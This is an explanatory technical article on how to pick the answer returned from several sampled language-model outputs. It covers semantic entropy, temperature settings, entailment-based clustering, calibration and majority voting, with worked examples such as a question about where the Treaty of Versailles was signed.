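# Choosing the answer to return from several sampled language model outputs

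## From several samples to one returned answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by a partly random process, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Researchers use that variation to measure uncertainty. An answer is more likely to be right if ten tries agree in meaning than if they split among five meanings. A user normally receives only one answer, so someone has to decide which one to return. That decision affects how often the system is right and how closely the uncertainty score relates to the answer it accompanies. Several of the best-known papers on measuring uncertainty describe their choice in only a sentence or two, in the methods section or an appendix.

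### Sampling, temperature and greedy decoding

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe how it builds an answer. From the question and the tokens produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker appears or the output reaches a set length. One complete output drawn at random in this way is a sample. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

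$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $s$ the output and $s_i$ its $i$-th token.

Temperature controls how random the picks are. The model first gives each candidate token a raw score $z_i$, and the software divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At 0.5 they are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and at 0.1 the top token's probability is more than 0.9999. Raising the temperature therefore makes samples less repetitive. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the usual default temperature for API requests is 1.0.

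Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, and sampling approaches it as the temperature approaches zero. Temperature divides all the scores by the same positive number, which never changes which score is largest, so, as *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out, the greedy output is the same at any temperature setting. However, it may not be the most probable complete output. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, greedy decoding starts with A. But if A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, each output starting with A has probability 0.3, while the one starting with B has probability 0.4.

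### Semantic entropy

Counting different outputs overstates uncertainty, because one answer has many wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Nothing of importance is uncertain there. Their remedy is to sort the samples into semantic clusters, putting two answers together when each implies the other in the context of the question (a second, smaller model does the checking), and to measure the spread over clusters. The measure is entropy:

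$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an output falls in cluster $c$. The result is zero when every output means the same thing, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when $k$ meanings are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over exact wordings is still 0.94. But two of the three answers now have the same meaning, so grouping them by meaning gives clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is only 0.33.

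No one can list every possible output, so $p(c \mid x)$ has to be estimated from the samples. One way is to add up the probabilities the model gave to the samples in each cluster. The other is to use the fraction of samples in each cluster, so a cluster with four of ten samples gets 0.4. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call the entropy computed from these fractions discrete semantic entropy. It works without access to token probabilities, and in their experiments it performed about as well as the version that uses them.

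The two papers also average differently. The 2023 formula takes a plain mean of $-\ln p$ over the clusters, while the 2024 formula weights each cluster by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, reports that the weighted version gave much better results.

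### Discrimination and calibration

One quality of a good uncertainty score is discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For entropy, the ranking is reversed, because right answers should have lower entropy. The definition printed by Kuhn and colleagues gives the correct answer the higher *uncertainty* score, which is evidently a slip.

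Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy gives a useful but far from perfect ranking.

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right. If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.8 and eight are right, the score is calibrated on those ten. If only five are right, it overstates accuracy by 0.3. In practice, confidence varies between answers, so evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. This only works for numbers on a probability scale, such as the share of samples in a cluster, because a value such as an entropy of 0.94 nats can't be compared with accuracy.

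Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in criticizing earlier work for testing almost only discrimination. In the four-question example, halving every confidence leaves the ranking score at 0.75 but lowers average confidence from 0.6 to 0.3, while accuracy stays at 0.5. Giving all four answers a confidence of 0.5 makes calibration perfect, but confidence then no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

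### The usual practice since 2023

Both measures require one answer to mark right or wrong, and ten samples with three meanings do not supply it. The common solution is to generate an eleventh output. Kuhn and colleagues computed entropy from ten samples per question, settling on a temperature of 0.5, and graded an answer from a separate run. The paper's appendix specifies a beam search for that run, with five beams and random sampling switched on, although later work tends to describe it as greedy decoding. Beam search carries several partial outputs forward at once and favours the most probable. Farquhar and colleagues drew their ten samples at temperature 1 and added a single output at 0.1, which they treated as an estimate of the model's "best generation" and used to assess accuracy. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, also generated ten outputs at 1 and one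 at 0.1.

Drawing ten samples is a convention that some testing supports. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples and saw no significant gain beyond ten, and the OATML post suggests that about five is enough. Code seems to need more. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* measured the entropy of GPT-4o's programs on 175 coding problems. The entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30 before levelling off, and the study used 30.

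Generating the returned answer separately from the samples used to measure uncertainty makes sense because each can then have its own temperature. The samples should be varied, since a meaning that never appears in them cannot count towards the entropy, while the returned answer should be as accurate as possible. Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature made samples more diverse but less often correct.

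The drawback is that the score is calculated from outputs other than the one the user receives. The eleventh output may belong to the largest cluster, a small one, or none, but the entropy is the same in every case. Lamb and colleagues call the procedure ad hoc, and in their tests entropy generally distinguished correct from incorrect answers better when the graded answer came from the most confident cluster.

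Some newer models no longer let the user set a temperature, so a separate low-temperature answer is unavailable from them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. It says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature too and that a request containing one still succeeds, so a developer who asks for an answer at 0.1 presumably gets one more ordinary sample and no warning. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1.

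### Choosing from the samples themselves

The alternative is to pick the returned answer from the distribution already measured. Xia and colleagues present majority voting and the extra low-temperature output as the two options in the literature, but voting is only the simplest of four families of rule:

- Counting rules return an answer from the semantic cluster that contains the most samples.
- Probability rules score each cluster with the probabilities that the model gave to its samples, sometimes combined with the counts, and return an answer from the top-scoring cluster.
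- Weighted-vote rules let each sample count for more or less according to the model's own assessment of whether that sample is right.
- Expected-loss rules, known as minimum Bayes risk selection, return the answer that is least wrong on average when each sample in turn stands in for the correct answer.

All four tie the answer to the samples that produced the score, so chance in the draw affects both. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) grades the majority answer from five samples, computes the entropy from the same five, and lists this overlap as a limitation. If four of the five agree by luck, their agreement both determines the answer and lowers the entropy, so some of the answers that owe the most to luck will get the most reassuring scores. Drawing more samples reduces this problem, and decoding the answer separately avoids it.

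No rule of this type can help when the samples agree on something false. Simhi and colleagues collected such errors on questions that the same models had answered correctly under a plainer prompt. One model was asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, in a prompt written in the voice of a child with a school project. It answered "J.K. Rowling", who is the book's author, not its publisher, with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy near zero. The choice of rule matters on questions where the samples disagree and at least one of them is right.

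### A running example

In this invented example, ten samples from a model give three different answers to the question "Where did Germany and the Allies sign the treaty of 28 June 1919?"

| Answer | Samples | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Versailles | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |

The last column adds up to a semantic entropy of 1.089 nats. Three equally likely meanings would give $\ln 3$, or 1.099, so the samples are almost as divided as three meanings allow. (The plain mean of the 2023 formula, applied to these shares, gives 1.108, which is above the maximum and shows why the weighting matters.) "Versailles" and "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" form separate clusters because the second implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. A signature at Versailles could have been in another room.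 The same thing happens with real data. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" ended up in different clusters, which made the model look uncertain about a date on which its samples agreed.

The most frequent answer, "Paris", is wrong. The treaty was signed in the Hall of Mirrors of the Palace of Versailles, which lies southwest of Paris, according to the University of Central Florida's *The Treaty of Versailles*. The mistake is easy to make because the peace conference met in Paris. Six of the ten samples name Versailles, but they are split among several clusters, so a rule that counts clusters returns "Paris" by four to three. An eleventh output at low temperature might do no better, because greedy decoding also begins with "Paris" if the model's probabilities for the opening words are close to the clusters' shares of the samples.

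The entropy of 1.089 describes the question as a whole, so it stays the same whichever answer the user receives. The share is specific to each answer, giving "Paris" a confidence of 0.4 and "Versailles" 0.3. A system that only had to flag doubtful questions would do well here, because the entropy is close to its maximum. A system that has to answer needs a reason to prefer one of the smaller clusters. The following sections apply the other rules to the same ten samples to see which rules provide such a reason.

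## Drawing the samples and grouping them by meaning

A system draws samples and groups them by meaning before it chooses an answer. The settings for these two steps can change which answer it returns, even when the model and the question stay the same.

### Fixed temperatures

Most work on semantic entropy uses a temperature of 0.5 or 1.0. The lower value comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who tried several temperatures with OPT, a family of models from 2022, to find the one at which semantic entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, peaked at 0.5 on both TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, which asks about passages of text. That temperature best balanced the variety of the samples with their accuracy.

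The case for a temperature of 1.0 is simpler. Dividing the scores by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the samples follow the model's own probabilities, and the share of samples in a cluster is an unbiased estimate of the probability the model gives to the cluster's meaning. At 0.5, the share estimates that probability under a sharpened version of the model. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 in 2024, although three of the four had settled on 0.5 the year before.

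The best temperature varies with the model and the dataset, although it was the same for Kuhn's two datasets. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics. With the largest, Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. With the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0.

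### Varying the temperature across samples

Monte Carlo Temperature avoids choosing a single temperature by giving each sample a different one. The user sets a range and a number of samples, spaces that many temperatures evenly over the range, and draws one for each sample. Cecere and colleagues took five samples over the range 0.1 to 1.0, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. They drew the temperatures without replacement, so every question got one sample at each temperature and only the order was random. The rest of the procedure, including the clustering and the entropy calculation, is unchanged.

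They compared the result with the best fixed temperature for the test questions, an ideal that nobody could know in advance. Averaged over all models, datasets and uncertainty measures, the AUROC of the mixed temperatures was 3.77% below this ideal. A fixed temperature chosen for its results on other models and datasets was 5.34% below, and a random fixed temperature was 5.85% below. For semantic entropy alone, the published figures average 3.0%, 5.1% and 6.8% below, in the same order. Mixing temperatures did worse than a random fixed temperature on one measure, the model's own assessment of whether a proposed answer is true (9.2% below the ideal, against 6.5%).

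These results concern the uncertainty score. Cecere and colleagues graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1, so their tests don't show whether mixing temperatures helps in choosing an answer from the samples. In a vote, the samples at 0.1 and 0.325 would mostly repeat the greedy answer and add to its share. Each answer's share of the votes would also no longer estimate the model's probability of giving that answer at any single temperature.

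On reasoning problems, the best temperature seems to vary even from question to question. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 solutions per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. The model solved different contest problems most easily at different temperatures, but its average accuracy over a whole dataset was almost the same at every temperature. Some of the differences between problems may be due to chance. In one case study, the model solved a problem in two of 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and in none at 0.9, but a model with a true success rate of two in 1,024 would fail all 1,024 attempts about 14% of the time. An answer that appears twice in a thousand samples is also of little use without a reliable way to check it, because it can't win a vote, so for voting the nearly constant average accuracy matters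 more than these rare successes.

### Fitting the temperature to known answers

Temperature scaling treats the temperature as a quantity to estimate. The user takes questions with known answers, feeds the model each question together with its reference answer, and records the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer. An optimiser then adjusts one number, $\tau$, to minimise the negative log-likelihood

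$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = -\sum_t \ln p_\tau(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reference answer and $p_\tau$ is the model's probability at temperature $\tau$. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to a token that turns out to be right, so it penalises misplaced confidence heavily.

Suppose a model always chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 2. At temperature 1, the higher-scoring token gets a probability of 0.88. If that token is right only 73% of the time, the average loss per token is 0.665. At temperature 2, its probability drops to 0.73, which matches how often it is right, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.582, so the fitted temperature is 2.

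Lamb and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, which they label Mistral. They also tried a second loss, selective smoothing, which works like the first where the model's top token is right but pushes the probabilities towards equality where it is wrong. A weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts.

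The questions came from TriviaQA, from Natural Questions, which collects questions that people typed into Google, and from SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage that the model can read. For each dataset, Lamb and colleagues used about 60,000 questions for fitting, 2,000 for choosing between versions of the loss and 2,000 for the final test. They recommend the method as something a user can do with a small held-out set. Their own set was large, but fitting a single number should take far less data.

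They chose between losses separately for each of seven formulas for semantic confidence, so one model can have several fitted temperatures on the same dataset. These temperatures ranged from 1.00 to 2.41. The results below are for the simplest formula, the share of samples in the cluster. The error is the calibration error, computed over bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Dataset | Model | Fitted temperature | Error, row labelled 1.0 | Error, row labelled 0.5 | Error when fitted |
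|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
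| SQuAD | Qwen | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

The gain is largest on Natural Questions, where the models are most overconfident. Llama answers 42.5% of the test questions correctly with beam search. If its accuracy was similar here, an error of 0.356 means its average confidence was roughly 0.78. The samples agreed with one another far more often than they were correct, and a higher temperature made them disagree more.

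All three models are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow instructions after learning to predict text, which may be why they need temperatures above 1. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models without this training are already calibrated over meanings in question answering, and that instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning breaks the calibration. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, also breaks it, so a temperature fitted on short answers may not suit a model that reasons first.

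On SQuAD, where the models answer about 95% of questions correctly and were already well calibrated, fitting the temperature made the calibration error slightly worse for Llama and Qwen and clearly worse for Mistral. It also worsened Llama's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For count-based confidence, the score rose from 0.051 in the row labelled 1.0 to 0.067 with the fitted temperature, whereas on Natural Questions it fell from 0.358 to 0.200. When a model is nearly always right, its samples should nearly always agree, and a higher temperature adds disagreement that the accuracy doesn't justify.

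The effect on discrimination was less consistent. Compared with the row labelled 0.5, Llama's AUROC for count-based confidence rose from 0.737 to 0.804 on SQuAD, but only from 0.737 to 0.746 on Natural Questions, where the AUROC for one of the other formulas fell from 0.739 to 0.709. The grading was also generous, because Lamb and colleagues drew up to four samples from the top cluster and counted the answer as right if any of them matched the reference. A user who receives only one sample may see somewhat lower accuracy at the same stated confidence.

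Lamb and colleagues also tested two methods with many more parameters, and on Natural Questions both did much worse than the single temperature. Llama's error was 0.149 with adaptive temperature scaling, which trains a small network to set a different temperature for every token, and 0.168 with Platt scaling, which adjusts the score of each word in the vocabulary separately. They suggest that most tokens are filler, such as punctuation and common short words, so a flexible method can reduce its loss by fitting those and ignoring the words that carry the answer. Their adaptive method often reached almost zero loss in training and still did poorly on test questions. A single temperature can't fit the filler separately because it applies to every token. Unlike either form of temperature scaling, Platt scaling can also change which token the model ranks first.

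A fitted temperature applies only to the model and kind of question it was fitted on. Llama's fitted temperature was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, though both datasets contain short factual questions without a supporting passage. A developer who fits the temperature on TriviaQA and uses it on Natural Questions will probably get confidence scores that are too high.

### Two labels that may be exchanged

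The labels on the table's two fixed-temperature columns may be swapped. As labelled, Llama's error on Natural Questions is 0.158 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.356 at 1.0 and 0.057 at 2.00. But a lower temperature makes samples agree more, which should make an overconfident model look even more confident and so increase its error. If the two labels are exchanged, the error falls as the temperature rises, from 0.356 at 0.5 to 0.158 at 1.0 and 0.057 at 2.00.

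For Mistral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was 1.00 for five of the seven confidence formulas, so their fitted results should equal those in the row labelled 1.0. For four of the five, they instead match the row labelled 0.5 to within 0.001. One of these formulas, for example, has an error of 0.100 in both. The fifth formula has an error of 0.053 at the fitted temperature but 0.080 in the row labelled 0.5.

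The labels were therefore probably swapped, but this is unconfirmed. The project page, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), has the same labels as the paper, and the only evidence of a swap comes from the published tables. The experiment's code would show whether the labels were swapped.

The fitted temperature has the lowest error on Natural Questions whether the labels are correct as printed or were exchanged, so the case for fitting there holds. For someone who can't fit a temperature and has to pick one of the conventional values, 0.5 is the better choice on TriviaQA and Natural Questions if the labels are correct as printed. If they were exchanged, the better choice is 1.0, which is also what one would expect from models whose fitted temperatures are almost all above 1.

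### How many samples to draw

Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 with Llama on Natural Questions. AUROC hardly changed, but calibration error fell with more samples until it levelled off at about ten to fifteen. Kuhn and colleagues had also found that ten samples were enough for discrimination.

Calibration benefits more because it depends on the size of each share, and a share from a few samples is a rough estimate. If a meaning has probability $p$ and the system draws $m$ samples, the standard deviation of its share is

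$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

For $p = 0.4$ this is 0.22 with five samples, 0.15 with ten and 0.10 with 25, and each further sample reduces it by less than the one before.

Ten samples may be enough for a usable uncertainty score but too few to pick the winner reliably. Suppose the model's true probabilities in the running example are 0.4 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Versailles". In ten samples, "Paris" will lead by one on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2.6, so another ten samples could easily put "Versailles" ahead. The expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation at about 276 samples. Close contests like this are the ones where the choice of rule matters, and no study of semantic entropy suggests drawing that many samples.

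Generating the samples takes most of the computation, because the model has to produce each answer token by token. The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of samples, from 45 pairs for ten samples to 300 for 25, but a much smaller model does the comparing.

### Grouping by two-way entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. To test this, researchers use a natural language inference model, which reads two texts and labels the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

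1. The first sample opens the first cluster and becomes its representative.
2. The program takes the next sample and pairs it with the representative of an existing cluster. It puts the question in front of both, because "Paris" alone states nothing, while "Paris" as an answer to a question does.
3. The classifier checks whether the representative entails the new sample, and then whether the new sample entails the representative. If both results are entailment, the sample joins the cluster.
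4. Otherwise the program tries the next cluster. A sample that matches none of the representatives opens a cluster of its own.

Comparing each sample with one representative per cluster reduces the number of comparisons, but it assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This holds for meaning itself but not always for the classifier's output, so the clusters can depend on the order of the samples.

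Suppose an eleventh sample in the running example is "the Palace of Versailles", and the classifier judges it equivalent to both "Versailles" and "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" but doesn't judge those two equivalent to each other. If the new sample comes first, it becomes the representative, and the other six Versailles answers join its cluster, which beats "Paris" by seven to four. If it comes last, the other two answers already have separate clusters, and it can join only one of them, which then ties with "Paris" at four. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they inspected their clusters and found that most were clear-cut.

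### How often the grouping is wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the classifier's judgements by hand on each dataset and found that 92.7% were right on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. When they raised the temperature to 1.5 and labelled another 100, accuracy fell to 61%, because many of the answers had become meaningless strings of words from the passage. Fitting a high temperature could therefore make the classifier less accurate, although the effect of a given temperature depends on the model. An overconfident instruction-tuned model may still write sensible answers at 2.00, even though many of OPT's answers were meaningless at 1.5.

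Lamb and colleagues audited the clusters for 100 Natural Questions items, each with ten answers from Llama. They asked Claude 4.5 whether every cluster contained a single meaning and whether any two clusters overlapped, and reviewed its judgements themselves. The clustering was correct in 94% of cases. Most errors were splits, in which the classifier put different wordings of the same refusal, such as answers beginning "I am not sure, but...", into separate clusters.

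If refusals with different wordings go into separate clusters, the vote can return a guess even when most samples decline to answer. For example, if six of ten samples decline in six different wordings and two others name the same person, the name wins with two votes because each refusal has only one. Putting all refusals into one cluster before the vote prevents this.

The classifier also makes mistakes with numbers and dates. It often fails to match "20" with "twenty", so Lamb and colleagues convert numbers to digits before clustering. It can also merge neighbouring days, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988", so they convert every date to the form year-month-day. A false merge can be worse than a split, because the merged cluster gets the votes of both answers and a high confidence, and the system may then return the wrong one.

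They also accept a full date as correct when the reference answer is only a year. This rule affects grading but not clustering, so the system would still count votes for "1998" and "1 October 1998" separately. The classifier is technically right to separate them, since the full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date. However, a user who asks for the year would regard both as the same answer.

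### Splitting and merging in the running example

"Paris" wins the running example because a difference in precision splits the six Versailles votes, much as two similar candidates split the vote in an election. If the system merges the two Versailles clusters, the result is reversed:

| Grouping | Votes for "Paris" | Votes for Versailles answers | Winner | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
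| Two-way entailment | 4 | 3 and 3 | "Paris" | 1.089 |
| The two Versailles clusters merged | 4 | 6 | "Versailles" | 0.673 |

Both rows use the same samples. Merging changes the returned answer from wrong to right, raises the winner's confidence from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the entropy by more than a third. It also leaves a choice of which wording in the merged cluster to return. "Versailles" is safer because all six samples support it, while only three support the claim about the Hall of Mirrors.

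Requiring entailment in only one direction would merge them in this example, but it can also let a vague answer link answers that disagree. If one more sample said "in France", then "Paris" and both Versailles answers would all entail it, and a one-way test could put all eleven samples into a single cluster. The entropy would then be zero, indicating complete agreement even though the samples disagree about the town. Prompts can reduce the problem before the answers are grouped. Lamb and colleagues put worked examples in front of each question to encourage short answers, which should also make the level of detail more uniform. Another remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with a graded measure of similarity, so that answers can partly support each other.

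Merging only helps if the samples contain enough of the smaller clusters, and that depends on the temperature. As a simplification, suppose the model picks among the three answers in a single step, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1. The expected shares at other temperatures are then:

| Temperature | "Paris" | "Versailles" | "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" | The two Versailles answers merged |
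|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.529 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 2.0 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.634 |

Without merging, "Paris" has the largest expected share at every temperature. With merging, "Versailles" leads above a temperature of about 0.42 and "Paris" leads below it. A low temperature favours the single most probable wording, so the most probable meaning can lose if the model spreads its probability over several wordings.

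## Returning the most frequent meaning

The simplest way to choose an answer is to count the samples in each semantic cluster, which requires only the text of the outputs. The rule has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ samples and group them by meaning, with all refusals in one cluster.
2. Count the samples $n_c$ in each cluster $c$.
3. Select the cluster with the largest count. If several clusters share it, apply a tie-breaking rule chosen in advance.
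4. Return one output from that cluster, with the share $n_c/m$ as its confidence.

Most papers call this majority voting, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. In the running example, "Paris" wins with 40%.

### Self-consistency

The rule became popular through a method for reasoning problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning 40 times per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. A program took the final answer from each output, usually the text after "The answer is", and returned the most frequent one:

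$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning plays no part in the vote. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 56.5% correctly with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis was that correct chains of reasoning end at the same answer even when they take different routes, while mistaken ones tend to end at different answers.

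Generating forty samples takes about forty times as much compute as generating one, but fewer can be enough. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) used eight samples per problem on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Dataset | One random sample | Greedy decoding | Vote over eight samples |
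|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 82.9 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | MATH | 28.0 | 30.8 | 37.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | 68.5 | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | MATH | 26.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 |

Greedy decoding beats a random sample every time, which supports generating the returned answer at a low temperature. But voting beats greedy decoding by about five to seven points.

### Ties and the choice of wording

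Ties are common enough to matter when there are few samples. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, drew eight samples per question from LLaMA-3-8B and found a tie for first place on 5.1% of questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. According to Chen and colleagues, standard self-consistency returns whichever tied answer appeared first. This is as fair as a random choice, because the order of independent samples carries no information.

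Other tie-breaking rules can favour certain answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) breaks ties alphabetically, which always favours option A over option B on a multiple-choice test. The rule changed accuracy on that test only in the third decimal place. Wang, Wang and Huang choose the tied answer whose tokens have the highest total log-probability. Every extra token lowers that total, so the rule tends to favour short outputs.

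The system also has to choose a wording from the winning cluster. Lamb and colleagues point out that any member could serve, since all of them mean the same thing, but this assumes the clustering made no mistakes. The most common wording is probably a safer choice than a random member, because an answer that the classifier misplaced is unlikely to be the most common one. In reasoning problems, the members of a cluster share a final answer but not the steps leading to it, so returning a random member may give the user a faulty argument for a correct answer.

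### What the count estimates

The probability that a sample lands in cluster $c$ is the total probability of all outputs with that meaning:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

If the samples are independent and drawn at the same temperature, the share $n_c/m$ is an unbiased estimate of this probability, and by the law of large numbers it converges to $p(c \mid x)$ as $m$ grows. If one meaning is more probable than every other, its share eventually stays ahead, so the returned answer converges to

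$$\arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x),$$

the model's most probable meaning at that temperature. The correct answer appears nowhere in this argument. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the result for self-consistency and conclude that accuracy on a set of questions settles at the fraction for which the model's most probable answer is right. If every wrong answer is equally bad, that answer is also the best one to return, judged by the model's own probabilities.

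The independence assumption seems safe for repeated draws from one model. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 samples per problem and found almost no difference between sessions beyond sampling noise (a correlation of 0.0007). Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, notes that the assumption could fail if, for example, a provider caches earlier results and reuses them.

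The winning cluster's share of the samples slightly overestimates the probability of its meaning, because the system picks the winner after seeing the counts. Nowak calculates that if a model gives each of two possible answers half the time, the more frequent one makes up 62% of ten samples on average, not 50%. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of samples.

### Two possible answers

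Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a coin flip decides ties. The vote is right when more than half the samples are right, so its accuracy follows from the binomial distribution:

| Samples | Vote accuracy if each sample is right 60% of the time | Vote accuracy if each sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.733 | 0.267 |
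| 40 | 0.898 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.022 |

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give an example in which each sample is right 60% of the time and voting needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the returned answer more likely to be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) identifies this as Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about committees, which says that adding members makes a majority vote more accurate if each member is right more than half the time and less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

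The number of samples needed depends mainly on the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this number grows as one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. The constants in such proofs are conservative. In the 60% case, where the gap is 0.2, the formula gives 115 samples to guarantee 90% accuracy, almost three times as many as the exact calculation.

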